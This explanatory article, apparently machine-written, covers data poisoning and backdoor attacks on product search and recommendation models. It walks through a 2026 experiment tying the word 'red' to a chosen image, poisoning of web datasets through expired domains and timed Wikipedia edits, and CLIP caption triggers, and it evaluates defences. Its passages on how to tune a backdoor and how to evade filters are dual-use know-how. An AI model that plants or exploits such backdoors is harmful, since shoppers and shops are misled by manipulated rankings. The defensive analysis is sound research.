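# Manipulating product search and recommendations through poisoned training data

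## How product search and recommendation models learn, and how they can be poisoned

Online shops use machine-learning models to choose which products each customer sees. A search engine ranks products by how well they match the words a customer types, and a recommender system ranks them using what the shop knows about the customer. Both learn to rank from data, much of it a record of what earlier customers clicked and bought. Data poisoning means changing or adding to that data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

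Suppose a shopper searches for "red dress" and one seller's dress comes up first. The same dress comes up first for "long red dress" and "red dress for a wedding", while searches for blue dresses give sensible results. Somebody caused this without breaking into the website, by adding a batch of examples to the model's training data that linked "red" to that dress. The model learned the link the same way it learns everything else. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that created this kind of link between the word "red" and one chosen picture.

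### How a retriever picks products

The part of the search engine at risk here is the retriever, the model that scores the products in a catalogue against a query and returns the best matches. Sonagara, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Retail Product Search*, describe the one that the American chain Target runs on its website and app. It turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 of them at Target) that represents the text. It does the same for every product, working from the title, brand, item type, category and sometimes a description. Training arranges these lists so that texts which belong together lie close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding $E_q$ and the product's embedding $E_d$:

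$$s(q,d)=\cos(E_q,E_d)=\frac{E_q\cdot E_d}{\lVert E_q\rVert\,\lVert E_d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The retriever returns the K products with the highest scores, the "top K". Target computes the product embeddings in advance, so a live search only has to embed the query and look up its nearest neighbours among millions of stored products. The results then depend on where the query's embedding falls. If training has shifted the embedding of every text containing "red" towards that of one dress, that dress becomes the nearest neighbour for those queries, even if its listing looks normal.

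Online shops rarely rely on the retriever alone to decide what shoppers see. Target also runs a keyword search and fills each position on the page by drawing at random, with fixed weights, from one of the two lists. A dress promoted by a poisoned retriever would therefore appear first in some searches but not in others, unless the keyword search also ranked it first. Target also filters the retriever's results by item type, category, brand, gender and size group. These filters would probably remove a dress from the results for "red kettle". They don't check colour, so they would let a dress of any colour through for "red dress".

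### Learning from matching pairs

The retriever learns from pairs of a query and a product that suits it. Target took about 20 million labelled pairs from its own logs. For each query and product, it computes a weekly score from purchases, additions to the cart and clicks, with purchases counting most. It treats the pair as a match only if the score stays above a threshold for several weeks. Products that shoppers often saw for a query but never interacted with serve as counter-examples.

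The training is contrastive: it raises the score of the matching pair and lowers the scores of the other products in the same batch. For a batch of $n$ matching pairs $(q_i,d_i)$, the standard loss (InfoNCE) is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\ln p_1+\dots+\ln p_n}{n},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\big(s(q_i,d_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(q_i,d_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the right product's share when it is compared with everything else in the batch, and lowering the loss pushes that share towards 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in score count. Target uses an extended version that also pushes unrelated queries away from one another and unrelated products away from one another.

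A false training example can change the model more than a true one. Suppose a query scores 0.8 with a suitable dress, 0.6 with a passable one and 0.2 with an unrelated product, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The suitable dress's share is 88%, so an example that names it as the match gives a loss of only 0.13. An example that names the unrelated product gives a loss of 6.1. Training pushes up the matched pair's score in proportion to one minus its share, so the false example pushes about eight times as hard as the true one. The formula gives a low-scoring pair the same loss whether it is false or true but surprising.

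One false pair would mostly affect what the model learns about that query. But if "red dress", "red kettle" and "red trainers" are all paired with the same product, the queries share only the word "red", and the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to move any text containing "red" towards that product. Correct pairs containing "red" counteract this, so the attacker's success depends on the ratio of false to correct pairs.

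Shops can't easily stop training their models on customer logs. When Target tried a public model that hadn't been trained on Target's logs, order conversion (the share of search sessions that end in a purchase) was 6.57% lower than with keyword search alone. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Stabilizing Large-Scale Embedding-Based Retrieval*, trained Walmart's retriever on roughly 900 million pairs from a year of logs, and found that refreshing the data alone improved recall in the top 20 by 2.67%. So shops have good reason to keep training on new records, some of which an attacker may have written. But Walmart gives half the weight in its loss to labels of relevance rather than of customer behavior, which should somewhat reduce the effect of fake clicks.

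### Recommenders

A recommender uses a customer's purchase history or profile in place of a typed query. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval (2026)* writes the score as $s(u,i)$, for a user $u$ and an item $i$, and selects the K items with the highest scores, as a search engine does. Some recommenders predict the rating that a customer would give a product. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models (2026)* describes others that predict actions, such as a click or an addition to the cart, from a huge table with a 1 wherever a user has already bought or rated an item. Amazon (2026) says the signals its own models use include products viewed, added to the cart or purchased.

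*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a common rule for training a model to rank an item $i$ that user $u$ has chosen above an item $j$ that the user has not. Training minimises $-\ln\sigma(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{uj})$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted preference and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This rule is closely related to the contrastive loss.

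Target's search engine also learns from clicks and purchases, so search differs from recommendation only in how much it relies on customer behaviour. A search retriever can use the wording of the query and the listing as well. The recommender that Li and colleagues attacked ignores descriptions and learns only from records of which customers interacted with which products, so an invented customer adds directly to its training data.

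### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. NIST calls the attack model poisoning if the adversary alters the model's parameters directly.

Either route can produce a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain signal, called the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a word in the query for a search engine, or an item in the customer's history for a recommender. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses popular products as triggers, so that anyone who has just looked at a bestseller is next recommended the target product, the one the attacker wants shown.

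NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because someone has to insert the trigger. That was an obstacle when triggers were odd patches on images. A natural-word trigger, which is an ordinary word such as "red", removes this obstacle because shoppers type the word themselves.

Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered queries for which the target appears in the top K. With $Q_t$ for the set of queries that contain the trigger and $d^*$ for the target,

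$$\text{ASR@}K=\frac{\left|\{q\in Q_t : d^*\in \text{Top}K(q)\}\right|}{|Q_t|}$$

A success rate means little without its K, because a target in eighth place counts as a success at K = 10 but a failure at K = 5. Papers also define the success rate differently. *AlignPoison* subtracts the rate at which the clean model would have shown the target, which gives lower and arguably fairer figures. The other number, clean performance, measures how well the model answers queries without the trigger.

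### Why ordinary quality tests miss a backdoor

According to NIST, poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in the standard metrics. A backdoor affects only a small set of inputs, so shops can miss it because they judge their models by average performance.

A backdoor can ruin the results for some queries while barely changing a model's average score. Target's offline test, for example, covers a little over 5,000 queries and uses NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards good products near the top of the list. The deployed model scores 0.880 on the first five places. If a trigger word occurred in one query out of 200 and the backdoor ruined the results for all of those queries, the average would drop to 0.876. Adding better counter-examples to the training data changed the same measure by 0.013, about three times as much, so a drop of 0.004 could easily be mistaken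 for a side effect of some other change.

A second limitation of the test is that the model ranks a fixed pool of about 200 products for each query, because indexing the full catalogue for every trial version was impractical. If the target product isn't in the pool, the test cannot show it rising to the top, although a displaced query might still change the order of the other products.

Researchers remove triggered queries before measuring clean performance, so it doesn't show the damage to those queries. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted backdoors in a retriever that feeds a question-answering system, including one triggered by the ordinary word "author". Answer quality on clean questions changed by less than two points out of 100. But a shop's own tests include the triggered queries, so damage from a common trigger word can show up in the results. "Red", for example,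 occurs in 491 of the 6,016 test queries that Zhang, Yu and colleagues took from a fashion dataset, or about one in twelve. If a backdoor ruined the results for all of those, the average score would fall by about 8% and someone would surely notice. A common trigger word therefore reaches more shoppers but carries more risk of discovery, unless the target product suits the query, as a decent red dress would, and the test may count it as a good result.

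### Three places to interfere

An attacker can tamper with the training data, the index the system searches, or the text an AI model reads while it writes an answer.

Only tampering with the training data makes a lasting change in the model. Deleting the false examples afterwards does not remove what the model learned from them, because that is stored in its parameters, so the shop has to retrain or replace the model. Even a replacement may inherit the problem. Walmart's engineers first trained their new model to imitate the old one's scores, to preserve what it had learned over the years. Their work does not test whether a backdoor would also transfer.

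In index manipulation, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and plants or rewrites listings or web pages so that an unpoisoned retriever ranks them highly. The attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) inserts new passages into a collection without retraining, and removing them ends the effect. Generative engine optimization, the business of producing web content so that AI assistants mention a brand, also changes the content rather than the model, whether by honest or deceptive means.

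When an AI assistant answers from search results, a page can manipulate the answer through prompt injection, which is text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Recommenders have a rough equivalent in "profile pollution", which *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems (2021)* contrasts with poisoning. In profile pollution, the attacker tampers with a real user's history to change what that user sees. Neither attack changes the model itself.

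In practice, manipulating the index can affect the training data. If a manipulated listing rises in the rankings and shoppers buy from it, those purchases enter the logs, and the next round of training may treat the listing as a proper match.

### Who could do it

What an attacker can achieve depends mostly on access.

| Attacker | Training data | The model itself | Index and pages |
|---|---|---|---|
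| Insider: staff or a contractor who trains the model | Can add, remove or relabel examples | Can change the training process | Depends on the job |
| Supplier of a ready-made model | Controls what the original model learned from | Full control until delivery | None |
| Outside seller | Only what listings, reviews, clicks and purchases contribute | None | Own listings and web pages |

The "red" experiment assumes an insider who can modify the training data and has access to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the example of merchants who train a search model to promote certain products, so the insider may well be acting on the shop's orders. This is the strongest position an attacker can have, and it requires no technical trick to gain access.

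An attacker may also supply the model that a shop starts from. Target started from a public model called e5-small-v2 and Walmart from one called GTE-base, and Ben-Tov and Sharif counted over 300 million downloads of another popular retriever by February 2025. Xu and colleagues study a malicious supplier who fully controls the model before delivery but has no control over the victim's documents. To promote a particular item, the supplier must know that it will be in the victim's collection, which is easy with a bestseller. The seriousness of the threat then depends on how much of the backdoor survives the shop's own fine-tuning.

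Outside sellers are far more numerous but have far less access. *IndirectAD (2025)* assumes an attacker who opens new accounts, making up at most 0.1% of the users in the training data, and doesn't know which model the shop runs. In *AlignPoison*, the attacker can only submit fake interaction histories, view the catalogue and query the recommender. Target's labelling rule would make such attacks harder, because clicks count for less than purchases and the pattern has to hold for weeks. Rare queries might be easier to manipulate, because the rule uses rates, and a few purchases can make up a large share of the traffic when there is little of it.

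NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None involved a shop, but in all three, outsiders sent poisoned material to a system that kept updating itself on what it received. Target and Walmart also train on what outsiders do on their sites, though in batches and after a lot of filtering.

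## The 2026 experiment that tied an ordinary word to a chosen image

The experiment behind the "red dress" example used pictures rather than product listings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, published it in April 2026 and later revised the paper. They trained an image search model to return a particular picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty whenever the query contained the word "red". The queries were about clothes, so if the cat came up, the backdoor had worked. In the commercial case the researchers have in mind, a merchant's product would replace the cat.

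### Searching with a picture and a few words

The model performs composed image retrieval, in which the query is a reference picture plus a short text describing how the wanted picture differs from it. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) gives the example "this dress but in red". *A Comprehensive Survey on Composed Image Retrieval* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 120 publications about this well-established research problem.

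The model turns the reference picture $x$ and the text $t$ into a single embedding and ranks the pictures in the collection the way a text retriever ranks products. Each training example has three parts: the reference picture, the text and the correct answer $y$. Zhang and colleagues built their search model on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching text similar embeddings. They then fine-tuned the model on two public datasets.

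FashionIQ is the dataset closer to shopping. For *Fashion IQ*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of dresses, shirts and tops from online product pages and paired each with a similar item. They asked paid workers to imagine a chat with a shop assistant and complete a sentence that began "Unlike the provided image, the one I want". One typical answer was "is shiny and silver with shorter sleeves". The training set has 18,000 examples.

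The other dataset, CIRR, consists of everyday photographs. To build it, Liu, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues showed workers sets of six similar pictures and asked them to write text that could identify only one picture in the set (*Image Retrieval on Real-life Images with Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models*, 2021). Zhang and colleagues trained on 28,225 of these examples. Results on CIRR show whether the attack works outside fashion, but they are less relevant to shopping.

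Each query in both datasets has only one picture marked correct, even when several would fit. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers compensate by counting a search as successful if that picture appears anywhere in the top 10 or top 50 results. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it can overstate an attack's success, because few shoppers will look at the fiftieth result.

The text alone is often enough to answer these queries, although they are meant to require both the picture and the text. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) gave eleven general-purpose models either the text or the reference picture, but not both. With the text alone, at least one model put the correct picture in its top 10 for 75% of CIRR queries and 27% of FashionIQ queries. With the reference picture alone, the figures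 were 30% and 6%. Training on such data rewards a model for relying heavily on single words, which probably helps a word-based backdoor, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Four ways to poison the data

Zhang and colleagues chose the triggers, "red" for FashionIQ and "flower" for CIRR, at random from common words. "Red" occurs in 1,532 of the 18,000 FashionIQ training examples (about one in 12), while "flower" occurs in only 116 of the 28,225 CIRR examples (about one in 240).

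They then compared four ways of tying the word to the cat:

- Full relabelling makes Hello Kitty the correct answer in every training example that contains the trigger word (1,532 on FashionIQ, 116 on CIRR).
- Partial relabelling does this to about 60% of them (919 and 70) and leaves the rest correct.
- Altered copies leave the original data untouched. The attacker copies other training examples, works the trigger word into their texts and gives Hello Kitty as the answer (again 919 and 70).
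- AI-written examples also leave the original data untouched, but a language model writes the new texts (the same numbers again).

The training itself is ordinary. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $f_\theta$ for the model and $y^*$ for the Hello Kitty picture, the model minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x,t),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x,t'),\,y^*\big)$$

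where $t'$ is a text that contains the trigger word. Both sums use the same loss, and nothing marks the false examples as false.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues used 491 test queries with "red" and 219 with "flower". In their revised paper, they say they sorted the existing test queries by whether they contain the word. In an earlier version, they say they inserted the word into some of them, which would make those queries slightly less like what people really type. To measure clean performance, they used 5,525 and 3,848 queries without the trigger and counted how often the correct picture appeared in the top K results. The table gives averages over three training runs.

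| Poisoning | "Red" on FashionIQ: success, K = 50 | FashionIQ: clean performance, K = 50 | "Flower" on CIRR: success, K = 5 | CIRR: clean performance, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| Full relabelling | 100.0% | 60.6% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| Partial relabelling | 69.4% | 61.9% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Altered copies | 32.9% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| AI-written examples | 0.6% | 55.7% | 2.3% | 61.7% |

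Full relabelling works almost perfectly, even under stricter cutoffs than the top 5 and top 50 used in the table. On CIRR it put Hello Kitty in first place for 98.6% of "flower" queries, and on FashionIQ it put the cat in the top 10 for 97.8% of "red" queries. Clean performance fell by about one point on each dataset. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since the attacker has removed every example that could teach the model what "red" or "flower" means.

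The result doesn't seem to depend much on the word or the picture. On CIRR, Zhang and colleagues also tied "purple" to Hello Kitty and "flower" to a picture that looks like a flower, and success stayed about the same under full and partial relabelling. The flower-like picture matters more for commerce because a seller would normally promote something that suits the search. Results were also similar across four versions of CLIP. The method also worked on a model that answers questions about medical images. After full relabelling, the model answered "not seen" to 99.6% of questions that contained "gray", while its accuracy on other questions held up.

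Zhang and colleagues also adapted some older attacks to CIRR, using as many false examples as in full relabelling. Adding a small white square to the pictures put the target first in 62% of triggered queries, and an earlier method that poisons image–text models through their captions did so in 19%.

### How far the share of false examples predicts success

Success falls as correct examples of the trigger word become more common relative to false ones. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, puts a number on this. Let $p$ be the number of false examples that contain the trigger word and $c$ the number of correct ones that remain. The share of the word's examples that point to the target is

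$$\text{share}=\frac{p}{p+c}$$

For "red", full relabelling leaves no correct examples, so the poisoned share is 1,532 / (1,532 + 0), or 100%. Partial relabelling leaves 613 correct examples, so the share is 919 / (919 + 613), or 60%. Altered copies leave all 1,532 correct examples, so the share is 919 / (919 + 1,532), or 37.5%. The measured top-50 success rates were 100%, 69% and 33%, so the share would have been a decent guess for someone who knew only the counts.

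There is some reason to expect this. Suppose the model can't tell the false "red" examples from the correct ones, and let $\pi$ be the probability it gives to the target. If the share is $h$, its average loss on these examples is at least

$$-h\ln \pi-(1-h)\ln(1-\pi)$$

plus a term for choosing among the correct pictures, which doesn't depend on $\pi$. This is smallest when $\pi=h$, so the model does best by giving the target a probability equal to the share.

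But the argument is weak here, because a probability doesn't by itself determine a position in a ranked list. The correct "red" examples point to many different garments, none of which would have anything like 919 examples. A model that looked only at the word "red" would therefore rank Hello Kitty above each of those garments even at a share of 37.5%, and success would be 100% in all three settings. Actual success was much lower because the model also uses the reference picture and the other words, which often favour garments that suit the query. How often Hello Kitty still gets into the top 50 depends on how many such garments there are, which the share doesn't measure.

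On CIRR, the shares for "flower" are nearly the same as for "red", but top-50 success was 95% with partial relabelling and 83% with altered copies. Even the top-5 rates in the table are well above the shares. The share therefore ranks the three settings correctly on both datasets but doesn't reliably match the success rates, and the close match on FashionIQ at K = 50 is partly luck. CIRR's heavier reliance on text may explain some of the difference.

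The estimate fails for AI-written examples. Their share is also 37.5% on FashionIQ, but top-50 success was only 0.6%, below the unpoisoned model's 2.0%. On CIRR, top-50 success reached 12%, compared with 83% for the same number of altered copies.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the false examples. Plausibly, the model learned to distinguish them from real ones. Altered copies keep most of a real worker's wording and a real reference picture, so a new query containing "red" closely resembles them. Text written by a language model may have a recognisably different style. The model would then minimise its loss by linking Hello Kitty to the combination of that style and the word "red", and a person who types "red" in an ordinary query would not trigger the link. The share is a meaningful estimate only if the false examples resemble real users' queries.

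However, clean performance in this setting fell by almost six points on FashionIQ and almost nine on CIRR, where the attacker had added only 70 examples to more than 28,000. The same number of altered copies lowered it by 2.5 points. Seventy badly written examples seem too few to do that much damage, so perhaps the training runs differed in some other way. These AI-written examples didn't work, but I don't think this shows that AI-written poison can't work.

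### An outsider who can only add data

An outside seller can't relabel the shop's records, so the correct examples stay. This limits what the seller can achieve with a common word. Rearranging the formula gives the number of false examples needed for a given share $h$:

$$p=\frac{h}{1-h}\,c$$

With 1,532 correct examples of "red" in the training data, an attacker would have to add about 2,300 poisoned examples to make up 60% of the total, and about 13,800 to make up 90%. The larger number is more than three quarters of the size of the whole FashionIQ training set. The poisoned share can't reach 100% however many examples the attacker adds.

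A real shop has far more correct examples. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of Target's 20 million labelled pairs contained "red", there would be 200,000 correct pairs. A seller would need to create 120,000 false ones through fake shopping to match the altered copies' 37.5% share, which gave 33% success in the top 50. Each false pair would also have to pass Target's labelling rule.

Rare words require far fewer altered copies. "Flower" had only 116 correct examples, and 70 altered copies, or 0.25% of the training data, got the cat into the top 5 for 57% of "flower" queries. But fewer people search for a rare word, so the attack reaches fewer of them. A word that has just come into fashion might suit an outsider best, because it has few correct examples in the logs and many shoppers may soon search for it. I infer this from the counts; Zhang and colleagues didn't test a new word.

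Making the altered copies also requires more access than an outsider has, because the attacker starts from the shop's own training examples. Writing examples from scratch is closer to an outsider's position, and the attack failed in that setting. But a seller who creates fake searches can type "red dress" exactly as a customer would, so the false records needn't look strange. The hard part would then be generating enough purchases and clicks.

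### Turning the effect up or down

An insider with access to the fine-tuning can also choose how strongly the backdoor links the word to the target without changing the number of false examples. Zhang and colleagues do this by slightly changing the reference pictures in those examples to make the examples harder or easier. Harder examples strengthen the link because the model learns more from them and, if the picture is of little help, has to rely more on the word.

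On CIRR, the weakening version cut the top-10 success of full relabelling from 100% to 5%. The strengthening version raised the success of partial relabelling and altered copies, but beyond a certain point, larger changes to the pictures added little. Random noise of the same size made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the particular changes, not from lower picture quality.

A seller might prefer a moderate rate because shoppers, rival sellers or the shop's own staff could become suspicious of a product that tops every search for "red". A product that turns up in a third of those searches looks like an ordinary strong seller. Zhang and colleagues add that a merchant may want to promote a product more heavily at some times than at others. However, the rate is set during training, so the insider would have to retrain the model to change it.

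### Two defences

A shop could try to remove the false examples before training, or to train the backdoor out afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested both.

The researchers first filtered the training data by similarity, expecting the parts of a false example to match less well than those of a true one. The filter did not separate the false examples from the clean ones. But this test, on FashionIQ, used the word "tank" and a tank-like target picture instead of "red" and Hello Kitty. A tank-like picture is a nearly correct result for "tank", so there is little mismatch for a similarity filter to detect. The filter would probably have a better chance of catching the Hello Kitty examples. The "tank" version is more worrying for a shop, because a seller's product usually does suit the search word.

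Composed queries also make filtering difficult because the text alone may describe the correct picture poorly, even in genuine examples. In a sample of 200 FashionIQ texts, Wu and colleagues found that 32% only compared the two garments, as in "has longer sleeves and is lighter in color".

Further training on clean data worked better against the backdoor. On CIRR, Zhang and colleagues trained a model for 20 passes on the fully relabelled data, then for five more on the clean data. Top-5 success fell from 100% to about 10%. But when the original training had used the strengthening version, success stayed above 60% after the same five clean passes.

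The clean data in this test was the original dataset, with the correct answers for all 116 "flower" examples. A shop that suspects poisoning rarely has such a copy. It would have to find records the attacker didn't touch, perhaps from before the insider joined, and those might be out of date.

Clean fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. In Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, backdoors in small language models with triggers such as "Zenith protocol:" still worked 99% of the time after one pass of clean fine-tuning. The smaller number of passes (one instead of five), the different kind of model and the choice of trigger may all matter. Ordinary training data presumably never contains "Zenith protocol:", so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, whereas every clean example with "flower" teaches the model a correct answer for that word. If so, retraining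 removes a backdoor more easily when its trigger is an ordinary word than when it is a strange one.

In other respects, an ordinary trigger word is harder to detect and remove. Khilar compared the parameters of fine-tuned language models with those of the trusted originals, without running the suspect models, and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 backdoors. The method works least well for common words, and an attacker who trained against it evaded detection without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also found that deleting the recovered word from every input cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, but this would be impractical for a shop if the trigger were a word like "red" that customers need in their searches.

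### From the benchmark to a working shop

Zhang and colleagues present product search as the natural use of their attack, but they didn't test it on a live shop. They assume an insider who controls the training data and fine-tuning, and that person may have simpler options, such as adding a rule to the ranking code that moves the product to the top. A backdoor would be easier to hide, because colleagues can read a rule, while a learned association is spread over the model's parameters and looks like a pattern learned from customers. Concealment would matter to a rogue employee or contractor, or to a shop that wants to deny favouring its own goods. A shop willing to promote a product openly could instead sell the position as an advertisement.

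The benchmark is also small. FashionIQ's test collection has 3,817 dresses, 6,346 shirts and 5,374 tops, so the top 50 is roughly the best 1% of a category. In a catalogue of a million products, that 1% would be 10,000 products, more than anyone would scroll through. The 69% and 33% success rates for partial relabelling and altered copies would probably be a good deal lower on a real results page. The rate for full relabelling should fall less, because it put the cat first rather than just near the top.

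A backdoor can also fail when a shop uses the model differently from the attacker's own test. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested CLIP models with known backdoors in several kinds of system. Three backdoors triggered by marks in pictures worked almost every time in image classification but almost never in text searches for pictures. A backdoor they built into CLIP's text encoder carried over to search and re-ranking. They didn't test the "red" backdoor. It also responds to text, so it might carry over too, but Zhang and colleagues trained it for queries that combine a picture with text, and it may not work as well on a typed query alone. The later experiments on text search, including one with "author" as the trigger, are a better guide to that case.

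The rest of a shop's search system would also matter, though this is an inference from how such systems work, not from any test of this backdoor.

Keyword matching would hinder a product like Hello Kitty, because a listing without the word "red" can't appear in the positions that Target fills from its keyword search. But a seller can easily add "red" to a listing, so keyword matching protects shoppers more from absurd results than from a mediocre red dress.

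Many systems pass the retriever's list to a second model, which re-ranks it. If that model is clean, it should move an unsuitable product back down, but it has limited effect on a suitable one because the poisoned retriever has already determined which products are on the list. The shop is better protected when a keyword search produces the list and the poisoned model only re-ranks it. As Xiang and colleagues note, a poisoned CLIP model can promote only products that are already among the candidates.

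How long the promotion lasts would probably depend on sales. If shoppers searching for "red dress" ignored the promoted item, it would become one of Target's counter-examples, the next round of training would lower its score, and the attack's effect would gradually fade. If shoppers bought the dress, the model could eventually keep favouring it even after the shop removed every false example. The Hello Kitty test can't show any of this because it involved no shoppers.

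Regular retraining on new records would resemble the clean fine-tuning that cut success to about 10%, at least if the insider had left or lost access. It would work less well if the new model started from the old one's parameters and saw only a few correct examples of the trigger word, or if the insider had used the strengthened version. An insider who stayed could also poison each new round, but would leave false examples in the data each time that someone could find.

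## Poisoning models trained on web data

Outside sellers may also be able to manipulate a shop's results without fake purchases. Shops such as Target and Walmart start from public models, whose makers train them largely on material from the web, where anyone can publish. An outsider might therefore publish material that trains a public model to favor a product, and the shop's model could inherit that preference.

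Experiments suggest that poisoned web data could shift a language model's choice between two brands, although later training removes much of the effect. None of the experiments below pushed a single product to the top of a real shop's results for an ordinary search word, and an outsider would face large obstacles to doing so.

### How few false captions it takes

Image–text models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of captioned web pictures that nobody has checked. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how few false captions would corrupt CLIP models trained on 3 million captioned pictures. To make a model misclassify one picture, they added copies of it with captions about something else, such as basketball. With three mislabelled copies, the model assigned the picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time.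 They also built a backdoor that made the model misclassify any picture with a small chequered patch in the corner. It worked 50% of the time with 300 falsely captioned pictures, or 0.01% of the data.

The captions had to vary so that training would move the picture's embedding towards the captions' rather than the reverse. Either change can lower the loss on a false pair, but moving the picture is easier when it comes with many different captions. In a search engine, that picture should then match queries about basketball more closely, but it would still have to outrank genuine pictures of basketball. Carlini and Terzis tested classification, where a picture only has to fit one label better than the others.

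Adding clean data did little to weaken the backdoor. 300 false pairs worked about as well among 3 million examples as among 50,000, although with only 75 false pairs the effect faded once the dataset grew past a million examples. Correctly captioned images hardly ever contain the patch, so adding more of them doesn't counteract the backdoor the way accurate captions containing "red" would.

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), later researchers designed stronger triggers and extended the attack to graphs and to federated learning, in which many devices train one model together.

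Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, came closer to product search by attacking a model that finds pictures from text. They fine-tuned CLIP on data that included 125 false pairs (0.08% of the total), each of which matched a caption about sheep with the same picture of an aeroplane. Afterwards, the aeroplane came first for 32% of new captions about sheep and appeared in the top 5 for 93%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen captions. Because the attack used an ordinary subject instead of a special trigger, it is a clear forerunner of the "red" experiment.

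Two simple defences worked well against a version of the attack that linked sheep captions to aeroplane pictures in general. Filtering out training pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly moved the highest-ranked aeroplane from about 2nd place to 49th on average. Further fine-tuning on a clean dataset cut the share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in the top 10 from 94% to 3% after only 50 small batches. However, a sheep caption on an aeroplane picture is an easy mismatch to spot, unlike a product that suits the search word.

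### Getting false examples into a public dataset

Both teams added the false pairs themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider could do it. Publishers of large picture datasets often distribute only a list of captions and web addresses, and anyone who uses the list downloads the pictures later. Some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2023, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, would have cost $60 a year.

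The attacker can change only the pictures, not their captions. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the label the attacker wanted. Again, the test was whether the attacker could control the label of one picture, which is easier than getting a product ranked highly among many similar ones.

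Attackers can poison text datasets by editing Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but dataset makers work from periodic copies of the site, and a false edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be copied before editors removed them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into the copied versions of 6.5% of English articles, leaving aside obstacles such as account bans.

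The researchers warned the maintainers of all the datasets they studied. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed since it was collected. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash, so a strict check discards usable pictures too. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a strict check would discard well over half of the remaining pictures. A hash also cannot show that a picture was already false when the maintainer collected it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each copy back for a day, by which time editors have undone about 90% of the edits they will eventually reject, compared with 50% after five minutes.

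They also searched two of the datasets for signs of real attacks and found none. Only one domain fit the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

### ToxicTextCLIP: a trigger in the caption

Search engines take text queries, so a text trigger matters more for search than a patch on a picture. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such triggers into CLIP during its original training. They used the rare letter pair "zx" and the sentence "Please return high-quality results." The model was meant to return pictures of boats when either appeared in a query.

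They trained each model from scratch on a million captioned pictures, drawn either from CC3M, the collection that Carlini and Terzis had used, or from YFCC, a noisier one. For the "zx" version, they took 20 pictures of boats and gave each five false captions, making 100 false pairs, or 0.01% of the data. Each caption described something other than a boat, with "zx" added. Since the captions had little else in common, the easiest way for the model to fit them all was to link "zx" to boats.

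The method is new in how it selects and writes the captions. A program picks captions whose background details suit the subject they describe, and a text generator produces variations on them. Simpler poisoning, using randomly chosen captions plus "zx", already put a boat first for 72% of triggered queries on CC3M, compared with 0.4% without poisoning. The refined captions raised this to 93%. The poisoned model classified ordinary pictures almost as accurately as the clean one (32.0% against 33.4%).

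Yao and colleagues then tried three defences. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the finished model on 100,000 clean pairs. RoCLIP works during training and matches each picture with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own. SafeCLIP, also used during training, is meant to separate safe pairs from suspicious ones. The table shows how often a boat picture still came first (K = 1) for a query with the trigger.

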